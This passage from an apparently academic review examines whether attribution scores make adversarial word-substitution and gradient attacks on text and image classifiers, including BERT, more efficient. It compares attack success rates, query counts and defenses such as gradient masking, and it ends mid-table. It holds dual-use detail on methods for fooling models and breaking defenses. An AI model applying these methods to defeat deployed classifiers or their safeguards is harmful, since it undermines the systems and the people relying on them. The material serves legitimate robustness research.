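If a rough ordering is enough, it could come from many sources besides a faithful attribution. One is part of speech, since nouns and adjectives tend to matter more to a text classifier than words like "the" or "of". Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020), in *FastWordBug*, computed deletion scores on 200 texts and counted how often the top-scoring word belonged to each part of speech. To attack a new text, they queried the target model to rank its sentences, then chose words within each sentence by part of speech alone. This cut a film-review classifier's accuracy from 87.0% to 13.0% with an average of 232 queries. An earlier attack that used the same kinds of misspellings but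 scored words individually cut it to 16.5% with 552 queries. On shorter news items, the part-of-speech method needed only slightly fewer queries (62 instead of 70). The part-of-speech counts come from a classifier's deletion scores, but they contain no information about the particular text under attack.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) also reports that most of its changes to news items fell on nouns or noun phrases. News items contain many nouns, so this means little unless we know how often randomly chosen changes would do the same.

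Word position could also provide a rough ordering. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each position contributes to next-word prediction in four language models. The pattern was stable across texts and barely changed when the researchers scrambled the words ($r > 0.99$). A red teamer could therefore rank the positions once and reuse the ranking for every text. The ranking would reflect the model's structure but not the words in the input.

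A preference for certain positions can also come from the attribution method. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. On sequences of periods and commas, gradient saliency for one classifier strongly favored the start of the text. Its position bias was 0.66 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients on the same classifier. If early words are also vulnerable in a real task, saliency could speed up the search by accident.

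No single rule about where to change a text works everywhere. Mozes and colleagues found that TextFooler mostly changed words near the beginning and end of film reviews, whereas *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (2023) found that changes in the middle had more effect on the language models of the time.

The substitutes matter as well. By HotFlip's estimate, a swap can have a larger effect when the vectors of the old and new words are further apart. In the data from Mozes and colleagues, the average distance between the two words was 0.52 in people's successful attempts and 0.44 in their failed ones. A red teamer could start with words that have distant substitutes, or many substitutes. One of the automated attacks in that study picks words in proportion to how many synonyms they have.

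Substitutes also tend to be rare. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found them consistently less frequent than the words they replaced, and the later data from Mozes and colleagues imply that a typical TextFooler substitute was about 12 times rarer. Some attacks may therefore succeed because they introduce words the model has hardly seen, regardless of which words are replaced.

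Perhaps the most important rival explanation is what all models trained on a task have in common. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built lists of word replacements using only how often each word occurred with each label in the training data. In one set of film reviews, "toilet" was associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones, so replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" should make a negative review look more positive. The lists needed no queries to the target model. With up to 30% of the words changed, they succeeded on 79.0% of film reviews and 39.6% of news items across 63 models of the time. The film-review figure may be inflated, because some replacements arguably change the meaning (one turns "average" into "mediocre").

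Yuan and colleagues made a second set of lists using the outputs of six models. These succeeded on 69.0% of news items, compared with 69.1% for an attack that computed deletion scores on each target and used 176 queries per item. Some of the six may have been among the targets, but the lists also worked against three models that had played no part in making them. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they succeeded on 68% to 74% of examples against these models, compared with 68% to 76% for TextFooler, which used about 24 queries per example. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a related pattern in which attacks often introduce words more typical of another label, and notes that such changes would also be expected to fool a model that only counts words.

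Models share vulnerable inputs as well as vulnerable words. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, used three models to train a detector of easily attacked texts and tested it on a fourth. For film reviews that were easy to attack on all four models, the detector scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a method based on the fourth model's own confidence. For reviews that were easy to attack on the fourth model but not on all of the first three, the detector did slightly worse (0.13 compared with 0.17), so it had learned only the shared weaknesses. It also had no advantage when TextFooler was replaced by an attack with different rules, which means the shared weaknesses depend partly on the search space.

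General knowledge helps in attacks on images too. Ilyas and colleagues improved one of their attacks by assuming that neighboring pixels have similar gradients, which is roughly true of image classifiers in general. The attack's failure rate fell from 11.6% to 4.6%, and the average number of queries in a successful attack fell from 1,781 to 1,117.

### Is a rough order partly faithful?

The main reply is that an ordering can't be better than chance without being partly faithful. A score that puts three of the four vulnerable words in its top ten partly reflects what the output depends on. By the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg call for, such a score could be faithful enough to guide a search.

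The gradient experiments support this reply more than they first seem to. One common image classifier takes 268,203 input values, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.002 with the gradient. A cosine of 0.2 is a hundred times larger, so an estimate can be wrong about a large share of the pixels and still contain a lot of information about the model.

Attribution methods also differ in how well they rank words. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tested how highly several scores ranked the words an attack had already changed. Gradient attributions consistently did best, and a score based on attention did notably worse when the attack had replaced whole words. But spotting a substitute, which is often a rare word, is a different task from predicting which original word to replace.

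The reply refutes the claim that success carries no information about faithfulness, but it sets a very low bar for faithfulness. A table of parts of speech also orders words better than chance for most text classifiers, so it would count as a partly faithful explanation of all of them, even those not yet trained. People use attributions to learn how a particular model responds to a particular input, which they could not learn from such a table. The disagreement is therefore about whether guided search succeeds because of this specific information.

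Both sides expect attributions to do better than a random order, so that comparison can't settle the question. A better test would compare attributions with orderings based on part of speech, position, the number and distance of substitutes, and proxy scores (attributions computed on a different model). If attributions from the target model found more failures with the same total number of queries, including those used for scoring, the likely reason would be information specific to that model.

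Another test would make the scores gradually less accurate. The success rate should fall steadily with faithfulness if accuracy matters, but stay high until the scores are close to chance if a rough order is enough. The test would need a search where accuracy could help, with many substitutes per word or a tight limit on changes. With three substitutes per word and no limit on changes, even a perfect ranking might show no benefit.

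Inputs are most informative when the rival rules rank the wrong word highest. The image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues attacked relied on words like "how", which a rule favoring nouns and adjectives would rank near the bottom. But a rule favoring the start of the text would rank "how" near the top, because question words usually come first. An input could rule out all the rivals at once only if the target model depended on a word that they all rank low.

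## The case that an attribution can be faithful to one question and not another

A third view is that faithfulness depends on which changes to the input the scores are meant to predict the effects of, whereas the argument over accurate scores and rough orderings treats it as a single quantity. The change could be a small nudge, a removal, a move to some baseline or a swap for a synonym. These changes can have different effects, so scores that are right about one can be wrong about another. An attacker only needs scores that are right about the changes the attack allows.

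### A model with a backup

Suppose a model computes

$$f = \min(1,\ a + b) + 0.1c$$

from three features that all equal 1, and that it fails when the output falls below 0.5. The output starts at 1.1. Since $a + b$ is 2 and the model caps it at 1, either $a$ or $b$ can supply the whole first term without the other. Removing a feature means setting it to zero.

| Feature | Gradient | Deletion score | Integrated gradients from zero | Shapley value |
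|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Integrated gradients raise all three features together from zero. The sum $a + b$ reaches the cap halfway, so the slope with respect to $a$ is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. For the Shapley value, which SHAP approximates, $a$ adds 1 in the orders where it comes before $b$ and 0 in the others.

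The gradient and the deletion score both rank $c$ first, although removing $c$ only lowers the output from 1.1 to 1.0. Removing both $a$ and $b$ lowers it to 0.1, which is a failure. A search that can remove two features and follows the deletion scores removes $c$ and one of the others, so it always misses the failure. Removing two features at random would find it one time in three, and following integrated gradients or Shapley values would find it every time. But these two methods don't help a search that undoes any change with no immediate effect, because removing $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the output at 1.1.

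Yet the zeros in the table are correct, since removing $a$ alone does nothing. Suppose the model and the scores stay the same, but the model now counts as failing below 1.05 and the attacker may remove only one feature. Then removing $c$ is the only attack that works. The deletion scores rank $c$ first, and integrated gradients ranks it last.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If integrated gradients start from an input where every feature is 0.5, $a$ and $b$ get zero and $c$ gets 0.05. These scores suit an attacker who can only halve features, because halving all three lowers the output by just 0.05.

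Shapley values have the opposite weakness when two features matter only together. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a model that predicts loan defaults. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the pair 2, so they rank late payments and inquiries above both. But deletion scores rank the pair first, because correcting either one lowers the risk score by 4, compared with 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries.

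With two corrections allowed, neither ranking leads to the best choice, which is to correct one half of the pair and the late payments. That lowers the risk by 7. Following the deletion scores means correcting both halves of the pair, which lowers it by only 4 in total, and following the Shapley values lowers it by 5.5. A search would find the best combination if it recomputed the deletion scores after the first correction.

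### The changes that each score fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear model to the target model's behavior on altered versions of the input, and use the linear model's weights as scores. The methods differ mainly in how they alter the input. Deletion scores, LIME and SHAP remove features, the gradient method makes vanishingly small changes, and integrated gradients scales the whole input down towards zero.

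Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that no set of scores can fit every kind of change. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that a linear model can achieve in approximating the target model. However well some scores fit one set of altered inputs, their worst error on some other set is at least $d$. If the target model is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem places no limit on how well the scores can fit.

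Han and colleagues also tested which attribution methods work best for different changes to the input. One of their neural networks predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 inputs, they altered the features with the lowest attribution scores, which should hardly affect the output if the scores are right. When they set these features to zero, the best methods were LIME, SHAP, deletion scores, integrated gradients and gradient times input. When they added random noise instead, the best were the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They found the same pattern when they altered the features with the highest scores.

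Replacing a word with a synonym is neither a removal nor a small nudge. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the eight methods suits inputs that jump between discrete values. A score made for synonym swaps would be

$$\max_{s \in S_i}\ \bigl[F(x) - F(x_{i \to s})\bigr],$$

where $S_i$ is the set of permitted synonyms for word $i$ and $x_{i \to s}$ is the text with synonym $s$ in its place. This is the largest drop in confidence that one swap can cause. For a 20-word review with 50 synonyms per word, computing it takes 1,000 queries, about six times as many as TextFooler's whole attack. It would also reveal every failure that a single swap can cause, so the red teamer would have done much of the search before it began. HotFlip's first-order estimate is a cheap but less accurate substitute.

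Scores can also predict the size of an effect without predicting its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In the linear part of the study, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted a feature's importance moderately well ($\rho = 0.26$) but not the direction of its effect ($\rho = -0.05$). The weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, did predict direction ($\rho = 0.41$). An attacker could therefore use the SHAP scores to decide where to intervene, but not whether to strengthen or weaken a feature. The SHAP scores also predicted importance better when the researchers intervened only at the last token, the position the scores described, than when they intervened at every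 token.

The usual tests of faithfulness disagree for the same reason. In the model with a backup, suppose one explanation names only $a$ and another names only $c$. Keeping only $a$ lowers the output by 0.1, while keeping only $c$ lowers it by 1.0, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. Removing $a$ doesn't change the output, while removing $c$ lowers it by 0.1, so the second does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that measures how well scores predict changes in the output, can each contradict the other two.

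They then rewrite eight tests in a common form and find that the tests differ in what they take an explanation to claim, which altered inputs they compare, and how they combine the results. They attribute the disagreement to these differences rather than to measurement error. The general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine these choices, so they have to depend on the explanation's purpose. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* settles one of them by specifying the interventions that the scores must predict. For red teaming, the natural choice of interventions is those in the search space.

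### Logits and probabilities

It also matters which output the scores describe. A classifier usually computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, and turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens if someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_i$ to $\nabla z_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. The gradient of the log-probability doesn't change, because

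$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and adding $g$ raises both terms on the right by the same amount.

For example, suppose a model has two features, $u$ and $v$, and logits $z_1 = 2u$ and $z_2 = 0$. Adding $100v$ to both logits changes the gradient of $z_1$ from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 100)$. By this measure $v$ is now 50 times as important as $u$, but an attacker who lowered $v$ would lower both logits equally and leave the model's predictions unchanged. The gradient of $\log p_1$ is $(2(1 - p_1),\ 0)$ before and after the shift, so it still shows that $u$ is the feature to change.

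*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an older image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of its content, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

The altered logit gradient is still faithful to the logit, but it doesn't describe the label, which depends on the differences between logits. HotFlip avoids this problem because it uses the gradient of the loss, normally the negative log-probability of the correct label. Srinivas and Fleuret also advise researchers who run deletion tests to measure the change in probability or accuracy, not just in the logit.

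The argument doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such extreme shifts. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) even found that methods like integrated gradients did better when they explained logits. Loss gradients aren't completely reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two models can have similar losses but very different loss gradients, and someone can also deliberately corrupt these gradients through training.

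### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much broader limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

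Suppose someone wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$, and has narrowed it down to two possible behaviors, such as rising and falling. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The baseline includes some values of the feature that are more than $\delta$ away from its current value.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behavior near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

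Then, for any rule that chooses between the two behaviors using only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behavior, and its sensitivity is the same for models with the second. Picking the second behavior at random with probability $\tau$ gives sensitivity $\tau$ and specificity $1 - \tau$, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

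The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. In a one-feature version, the feature is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls as $f(x) = 2 - x$. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. In general, for any behavior near the input, adjusting the model's slope further away can produce any chosen score.

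The same example shows that the theorem has little bearing on removing a feature. Setting the feature to zero lowers the output of both models by exactly 1, which is the score. The models in the general proof are sums of one-feature functions, and for these a complete and linear score always equals the average effect of replacing the feature with baseline values. The scores are therefore perfectly faithful to the effect of replacing a feature, even though they predict the effect of nudging it no better than random guessing.

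The theorem therefore matters most to an attacker who makes small changes and uses integrated gradients or SHAP to choose their direction. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the gradient to distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the changes are small enough. This result doesn't guarantee that the gradient is reliable for larger changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves impossibility results for gradients, many of which apply to any explanation computed from the raw gradient.

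The worst case is also a stricter standard than a red teamer needs. A search can benefit from scores that are right more often than not on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, they show that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof assumes a baseline that averages zero.)

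They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing. The networks were small, and testing single pixels gives little evidence about attacks that change many pixels at once.

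Finally, the theorem limits what can be inferred from the attribution alone, but a guided search also runs the target model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries as the reliable alternative, although these can take a lot of compute. Their example has ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input. It takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90%. An attribution that is sometimes wrong could still be worth using if it reduces that number.

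Scoring features in groups may avoid some of these limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can succeed. In the model with a backup, removing $a$ and $b$ together gives the pair a deletion score of 1, ten times the score of $c$. But someone has to decide which groups to test, and even a 20-word text has 190 pairs of words.

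### Correct gradients that mislead a search

A gradient that is exactly right about tiny changes can still be useless for predicting the effect of the larger changes an attacker makes. Suppose the loss is $J(x) = x + 0.02\sin(100x)$, a steady climb with a small ripple. At $x = \pi/100$ the slope is $-1$, so an attacker who follows the gradient to raise the loss would move left. Moving left by 1 lowers the loss by about 1, while moving right by 1 raises it by about 1. The average slope over either step is about 1, which correctly indicates that the attacker should move right.

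*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reported this problem in an image classifier. Its developers had trained it on images altered by a single gradient step, to make it resist attacks of that kind. Such training can succeed either by making the model harder to fool or by making its loss curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step no longer finds a change that fools it.

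This classifier mislabeled 22.0% of ordinary images and 26.6% of images altered by a step along its own gradient, so it looked robust. A step computed on a different, undefended model raised the error to 36.3%, and a small random step followed by a step along the classifier's own gradient raised it to 64.8%. The classifier's gradient was larger on average than that of the same network without the special training, so it had not vanished. The network without the special training had an error of 69.6% after a step along its own gradient.

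Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Some of the defenses produced incorrect gradients, which were either random or numerically wrong. Others included steps with no useful slope. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel value before classifying the image, small changes usually do nothing, and the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere.

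Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by computing the output normally but using the slope of a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. This gradient is deliberately inaccurate about tiny changes, but it guides the attack well. So a failed gradient search is weak evidence that a model is robust. The paper lists warning signs, such as random search finding failures that the gradient search misses, or attacks without access to the model's internals doing better than attacks with it.

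### Can the view be wrong?

This view could be used to excuse any result. If a guided search succeeds, a defender of the attribution can call it faithful to that attack, and if the search fails, the defender can say that the attack made the wrong kind of change. The adjustable settings in faithfulness tests make this easy. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three in typical tests and shows that people can use them to manipulate the results.

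Outsiders may not notice that an explanation was cherry-picked. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that quality scores often varied more between random seeds than between honest and cherry-picked explanations. It recommends reducing hidden choices and checking explanations against a specification stated in advance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, similarly want researchers to define the problem formally before they design a method. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics, which are of little use until someone says how to interpret them.

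This view makes predictions once we specify the attack. Gradients of the loss should work well for small changes to the input, and deletion scores should work well for removing single words. Integrated gradients or Shapley values should do better when features are redundant, and worse when features matter only in combination. Han and colleagues confirmed one such prediction by finding that the best methods for removal differed from the best methods for noise.

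But this test was easy to pass for methods that learn from removing features, because the test also removes features. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that a faithfulness test that blanks out parts of an image favored an attribution method that works the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that complete methods trivially pass any test of whether scores add up to the change in output. Han and colleagues also measured only changes in the output, not how often a search found failures.

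The evidence from text attacks is harder to interpret. Mozes and colleagues found a weak correlation between deletion scores and people's success at replacing words. That fits this view, but it would also fit the claim that a search needs only a rough ranking of the words.

A sharper test would run two attacks on the same model, one that removes words and one that replaces them, after researchers had predicted which score should work better in each. If the type of change matters, the better score for one attack should be the worse score for the other. If a rough ordering is enough, both scores should do about equally well in both attacks. If one score did better in both, that would count against the view that the type of change matters, unless that score was more accurate for both kinds of change. Researchers could check this by measuring the effects of removals and replacements directly.

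## Do attributions beat a random order or scores from another model?

On text, searches guided by the target model's attributions usually find more failures than searches in a random order, but often by only one or two percentage points. The difference grows when a search can make only a few of many possible changes. Searches guided by a different model's scores seem to find almost as many failures as those guided by the target's own, although the experiments that suggest this have gaps.

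### The same search in different orders

Papers that introduce a new attack often also loosen the rules on substitutes, which can by itself raise the success rate. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Searching for a Search Method* by giving every search method the same substitutes and the same checks on meaning and grammar. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The texts were Yelp business reviews, short film reviews from the Movie Reviews dataset and, for BERT only, sentence pairs where the model judges whether one follows from the other.

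Substitutes came from HowNet and WordNet, which are databases of word meanings, or from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar meanings lie close together. That makes 15 combinations of model, dataset and source of substitutes, and the table shows two of those that use BERT. Several of the methods work like TextFooler's loop and differ only in which word they try next. To get a word's deletion score, masking replaces the word with a placeholder, while deletion removes it.

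| Order | Yelp, HowNet: success | Queries | Words changed | Movie Reviews, GloVe: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 92.3% | 344 | 4.7% | 17.8% | 28 | 9.4% |
| Deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 17.0% | 29 | 9.6% |
| Gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% | 19.8% | 14 | 8.6% |
| Random | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 17.6% | 12 | 10.1% |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks, which makes a method that breaks only the easy texts look more efficient. The shares of changed words come from texts that every method broke.

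On Yelp, masking broke 20 percentage points more of the reviews than the random order did. The gradient beat the random order by only 5.3 points but used a third fewer queries. On Movie Reviews, masking broke just one more review out of 500 than the random order did, and it needed more than twice as many queries. Deletion did slightly worse than the random order.

Results for most of the 15 combinations were closer to those for Movie Reviews than to those for Yelp. Masking beat the random order in all 15, but its median lead was only 1.9 points. The gradient beat the random order in twelve, tied in one and lost in two, with a median lead of 1.0 point.

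But success rates understate the benefit. In all 15 combinations, the random order changed 7% to 80% more words than masking did to break the same texts. A failure means more when the altered text is close to the original, so a search that changes fewer words finds better failures even when it doesn't find many more.

Scoring words by masking also takes more queries than using a random order. On Yelp with GloVe substitutes, attacks guided by masking succeeded on 33.2% of the reviews with 187 queries each, while the random order succeeded on 29.9% with 61. The gradient matched masking's success rate with 55 queries, but it requires access to the model's internals. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries, masking and deletion did worse than the random order only under the tightest caps.

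In one case, the attributions did worse than a random order. With HowNet substitutes, the gradient order broke 68.4% of sentence pairs and the random order broke 82.6%. With 1,000 pairs, a 14-point gap is far too large to be chance. Uninformative scores should have roughly matched the random order, so these must have led the search to words whose substitutes had little effect. A possible reason is that the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, and a HowNet substitute's vector may be far away.

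An order designed for word replacement did better than any in the table. It multiplies a word's masking score by the largest drop in confidence from any of its substitutes, so it includes the synonym-swap score described earlier. It beat masking in all 15 combinations. On Movie Reviews with HowNet substitutes, it broke 73.6% of the reviews, compared with 53.6% for masking and 48.8% for the random order. This is good evidence that a more accurate order can help a great deal if it is accurate about the changes the attack makes.

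But this accuracy raised the average number of queries from 58 to 205, as the earlier estimate for synonym-swap scores suggested it would. With 214 queries, a search that tests every possible swap, keeps the best and repeats broke 78.6%. A red teamer who can make enough queries to use the accurate order can therefore do better with this search, which needs no order.

### Text length, substitutes and room for change

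The strictness of the GloVe rules may explain why the order matters so much on Yelp and so little on Movie Reviews. The rules require the vectors of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Berger and colleagues found that words in the vocabulary have 0.72 substitutes on average, and that words with at least one have 2.63 on average. This means that only about 27% of words have a substitute.

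If the words in film reviews are typical, a 20-word review has about five words that the search can change. At 2.63 substitutes each, trying them all takes about 13 queries, close to the 12 that the random order used. With so few options, the result depends mostly on whether any of those five words is a weak spot, so sorting them changes little.

Yelp reviews average about 150 words, and HowNet offers more substitutes. If each of $W$ words has $T$ substitutes, the number of altered texts is

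$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

If a text has five replaceable words with three substitutes each, there are 1,023 altered versions, and a computer could test them all. With fifty words and five substitutes each, there are about $10^{39}$.

Even in a large search space, the order can affect the success rate only if something stops the search before it reaches the important words. In these experiments, it was probably the check on meaning, which limits how much the altered text can differ from the original. Every replacement adds to the difference, so a search that replaces unimportant words first may reach the limit before it gets to the important ones.

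The figures for BERT fit this explanation. With HowNet substitutes, masking beat the random order by 20.0 points on Yelp, 4.8 on Movie Reviews and 2.5 on sentence pairs, which are also short. On Yelp, the lead shrank to 3.3 points with GloVe substitutes and 1.4 with WordNet.

Masking's lead over a random order doesn't depend on length alone, however. Against the LSTM with HowNet substitutes, masking led by 13.0 points on the short film reviews and by 6.9 on the longer Yelp reviews. A random order already succeeded on 88.3% of those Yelp reviews, so a better order had little room to improve.

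### Benchmarks that are too easy

Berger and colleagues also attacked BERT with the checks removed, so that any of a word's 50 nearest neighbors could replace it. On Movie Reviews, masking and the random order then both reached a success rate of 99.6%. Masking still changed fewer words (16.6% compared with 20.2%) and used fewer queries, including those needed to compute its scores (154 compared with 173). On sentence pairs, both orders reached 100%. Without the checks, the search has no allowance to use up, so a poor order wastes changes and queries but no longer makes the search miss a failure.

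Much cruder methods came close. One picked both the word and the substitute at random and kept the change if it helped the attack. In a single pass through each review, it flipped the label on 68.3% of the film reviews with an average of 12 queries. Always taking the most distant substitute raised the success rate to 78.3% with 11 queries. A version that kept sampling until the label flipped succeeded on 98.7% with 16 queries, about a tenth as many as masking used.

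With the checks restored, continued random sampling broke 17.3% of the film reviews using half as many queries as masking, which broke 17.8%. The comparison is slightly unfair because only this version of random sampling could change the same word more than once.

Berger and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't support meaningful research on search methods, because the checks leave almost nothing to search, and without them the models are so brittle that nearly any search succeeds. Their own method samples substitutes at random to estimate a promising direction, yet with the checks on, its success rate on film reviews was the same in every run. This suggests that it was sampling nearly everything the rules allowed.

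Where the order hardly matters, even perfect scores would only tie with a random order, which is a strong objection to using the benchmarks as evidence on either side. Small leads are also hard to interpret. Repeated runs of the random order on film reviews had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a lead of a point or less in any single comparison could easily be luck, though luck is unlikely to explain masking's 15 wins out of 15.

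The near-perfect success rates without checks may also be inflated. Continued random sampling changed 37.5% of the words in a film review, with no check that the new words meant the same thing. Many of the resulting texts may no longer express the original opinion, in which case the model's new label would be correct.

The most informative tests are between these extremes, allowing many substitutes but firmly limiting how much can change. In one such test, Yelp with HowNet substitutes, the attributions clearly helped.

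### Attacks that see only the label

*LimeAttack* tests another tightly limited search. The attacker sees only the target model's predicted label, and an attack succeeds only if it changes less than 10% of the words. In a typical film review, that is one or two words, each with up to 50 possible substitutes.

This attack did worse when it chose words at random. Its success rate against BERT fell from 39.3% to 30.1% on Movie Reviews and from 36.5% to 32.1% on another set of film reviews. (The paper describes the second drop as 6%, but these figures give 4.4 points.) Yoo and colleagues, also attacking BERT, had found a lead of just 0.2 points on Movie Reviews under the strict GloVe rules.

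The missing confidence scores probably widen the gap too. TextFooler checks whether each replacement lowered the model's confidence, so every query provides some information even when the order is poor. An attacker who sees only labels gets almost no information until the label flips, and so depends more on choosing the right words from the start.

The LIME scores must be rough. The attack gives LIME only as many masked copies of the text as there are words, so for a 20-word review it has to estimate 20 weights from 20 labels. SHAP did no better with so few queries. The nine-point lead from these scores suggests that a search can benefit from a crude order.

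More recent attacks still choose words this way. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) attacks detectors of machine-generated text and reports that choosing tokens (words or pieces of words) at random lowered the success rate by about 21 points. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) ranks words by LIME or by how much masking them lowers the correct label's logit. As explained earlier, logit-based scores can mislead an attacker.

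### Scores from another model

If a guided search needs information specific to the target model, scores from a different model should help much less. In *Explain2Attack*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) trained a network to pick out the few words in a text that best predict its label. They trained it on different reviews from the target's, such as Yelp reviews when the target classified IMDB film reviews. They then used this network to rank the words of each text, without querying the target, and passed the ranking to TextFooler's word-replacement loop.

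The proxy scores worked about as well as TextFooler's deletion scores. On IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.18% to 11.32% with the proxy and to 11.88% with TextFooler. The attack averaged 873.5 queries with the proxy and 980.5 with TextFooler. Across eight combinations of target and dataset, the two attacks left accuracies within 0.6 points of each other.

The query counts suggest that the proxy's ranking was still worse. An IMDB review averages 215 words, so TextFooler uses about 215 queries for scoring and 765 for trying substitutes. The proxy needs no queries for scoring but used 873.5 for substitutes, about 14% more. Against the LSTM, the same calculation gives about 55% more. The proxy also changed more words in all eight combinations. Against BERT on IMDB, for example, it changed an average of 22 words, compared with 18.7 for TextFooler.

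Hossam and colleagues report that their attack needs fewer queries per changed word, 39.7 compared with 52.5 for BERT on IMDB. But this figure can be lower partly because a method changes more words, which is a disadvantage in an attack meant to leave the text almost intact.

The larger problem is that the comparison has no random-order control. When Yoo and colleagues replaced masking scores with a random order, they also found a similar success rate, more changed words and no queries spent on scoring. Explain2Attack's results therefore can't show that the proxy scores contributed anything. TextFooler's failure with random words, described earlier, is some indirect evidence that they did, but that test limited the share of changed words and Explain2Attack did not.

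*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) provides the missing control. Its attack multiplies two scores for each word. The first is the word's attention weight in a small model trained on another dataset, such as Yelp reviews when the target classifies IMDB reviews. To get the second, the attack makes every permitted replacement for the word, groups the resulting texts by similarity and queries the target on one text from each group. The second score is the largest drop in the target's confidence, so it is a version of the synonym-swap score that needs fewer queries.

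They then removed one or both scores. The table gives the success rate against BERT, the share of words changed and the average number of queries. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs.

| Order | IMDB | Yelp | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5%, 13.3%, 508 | 87.3%, 15.0%, 306 | 88.8%, 14.3%, 60 |
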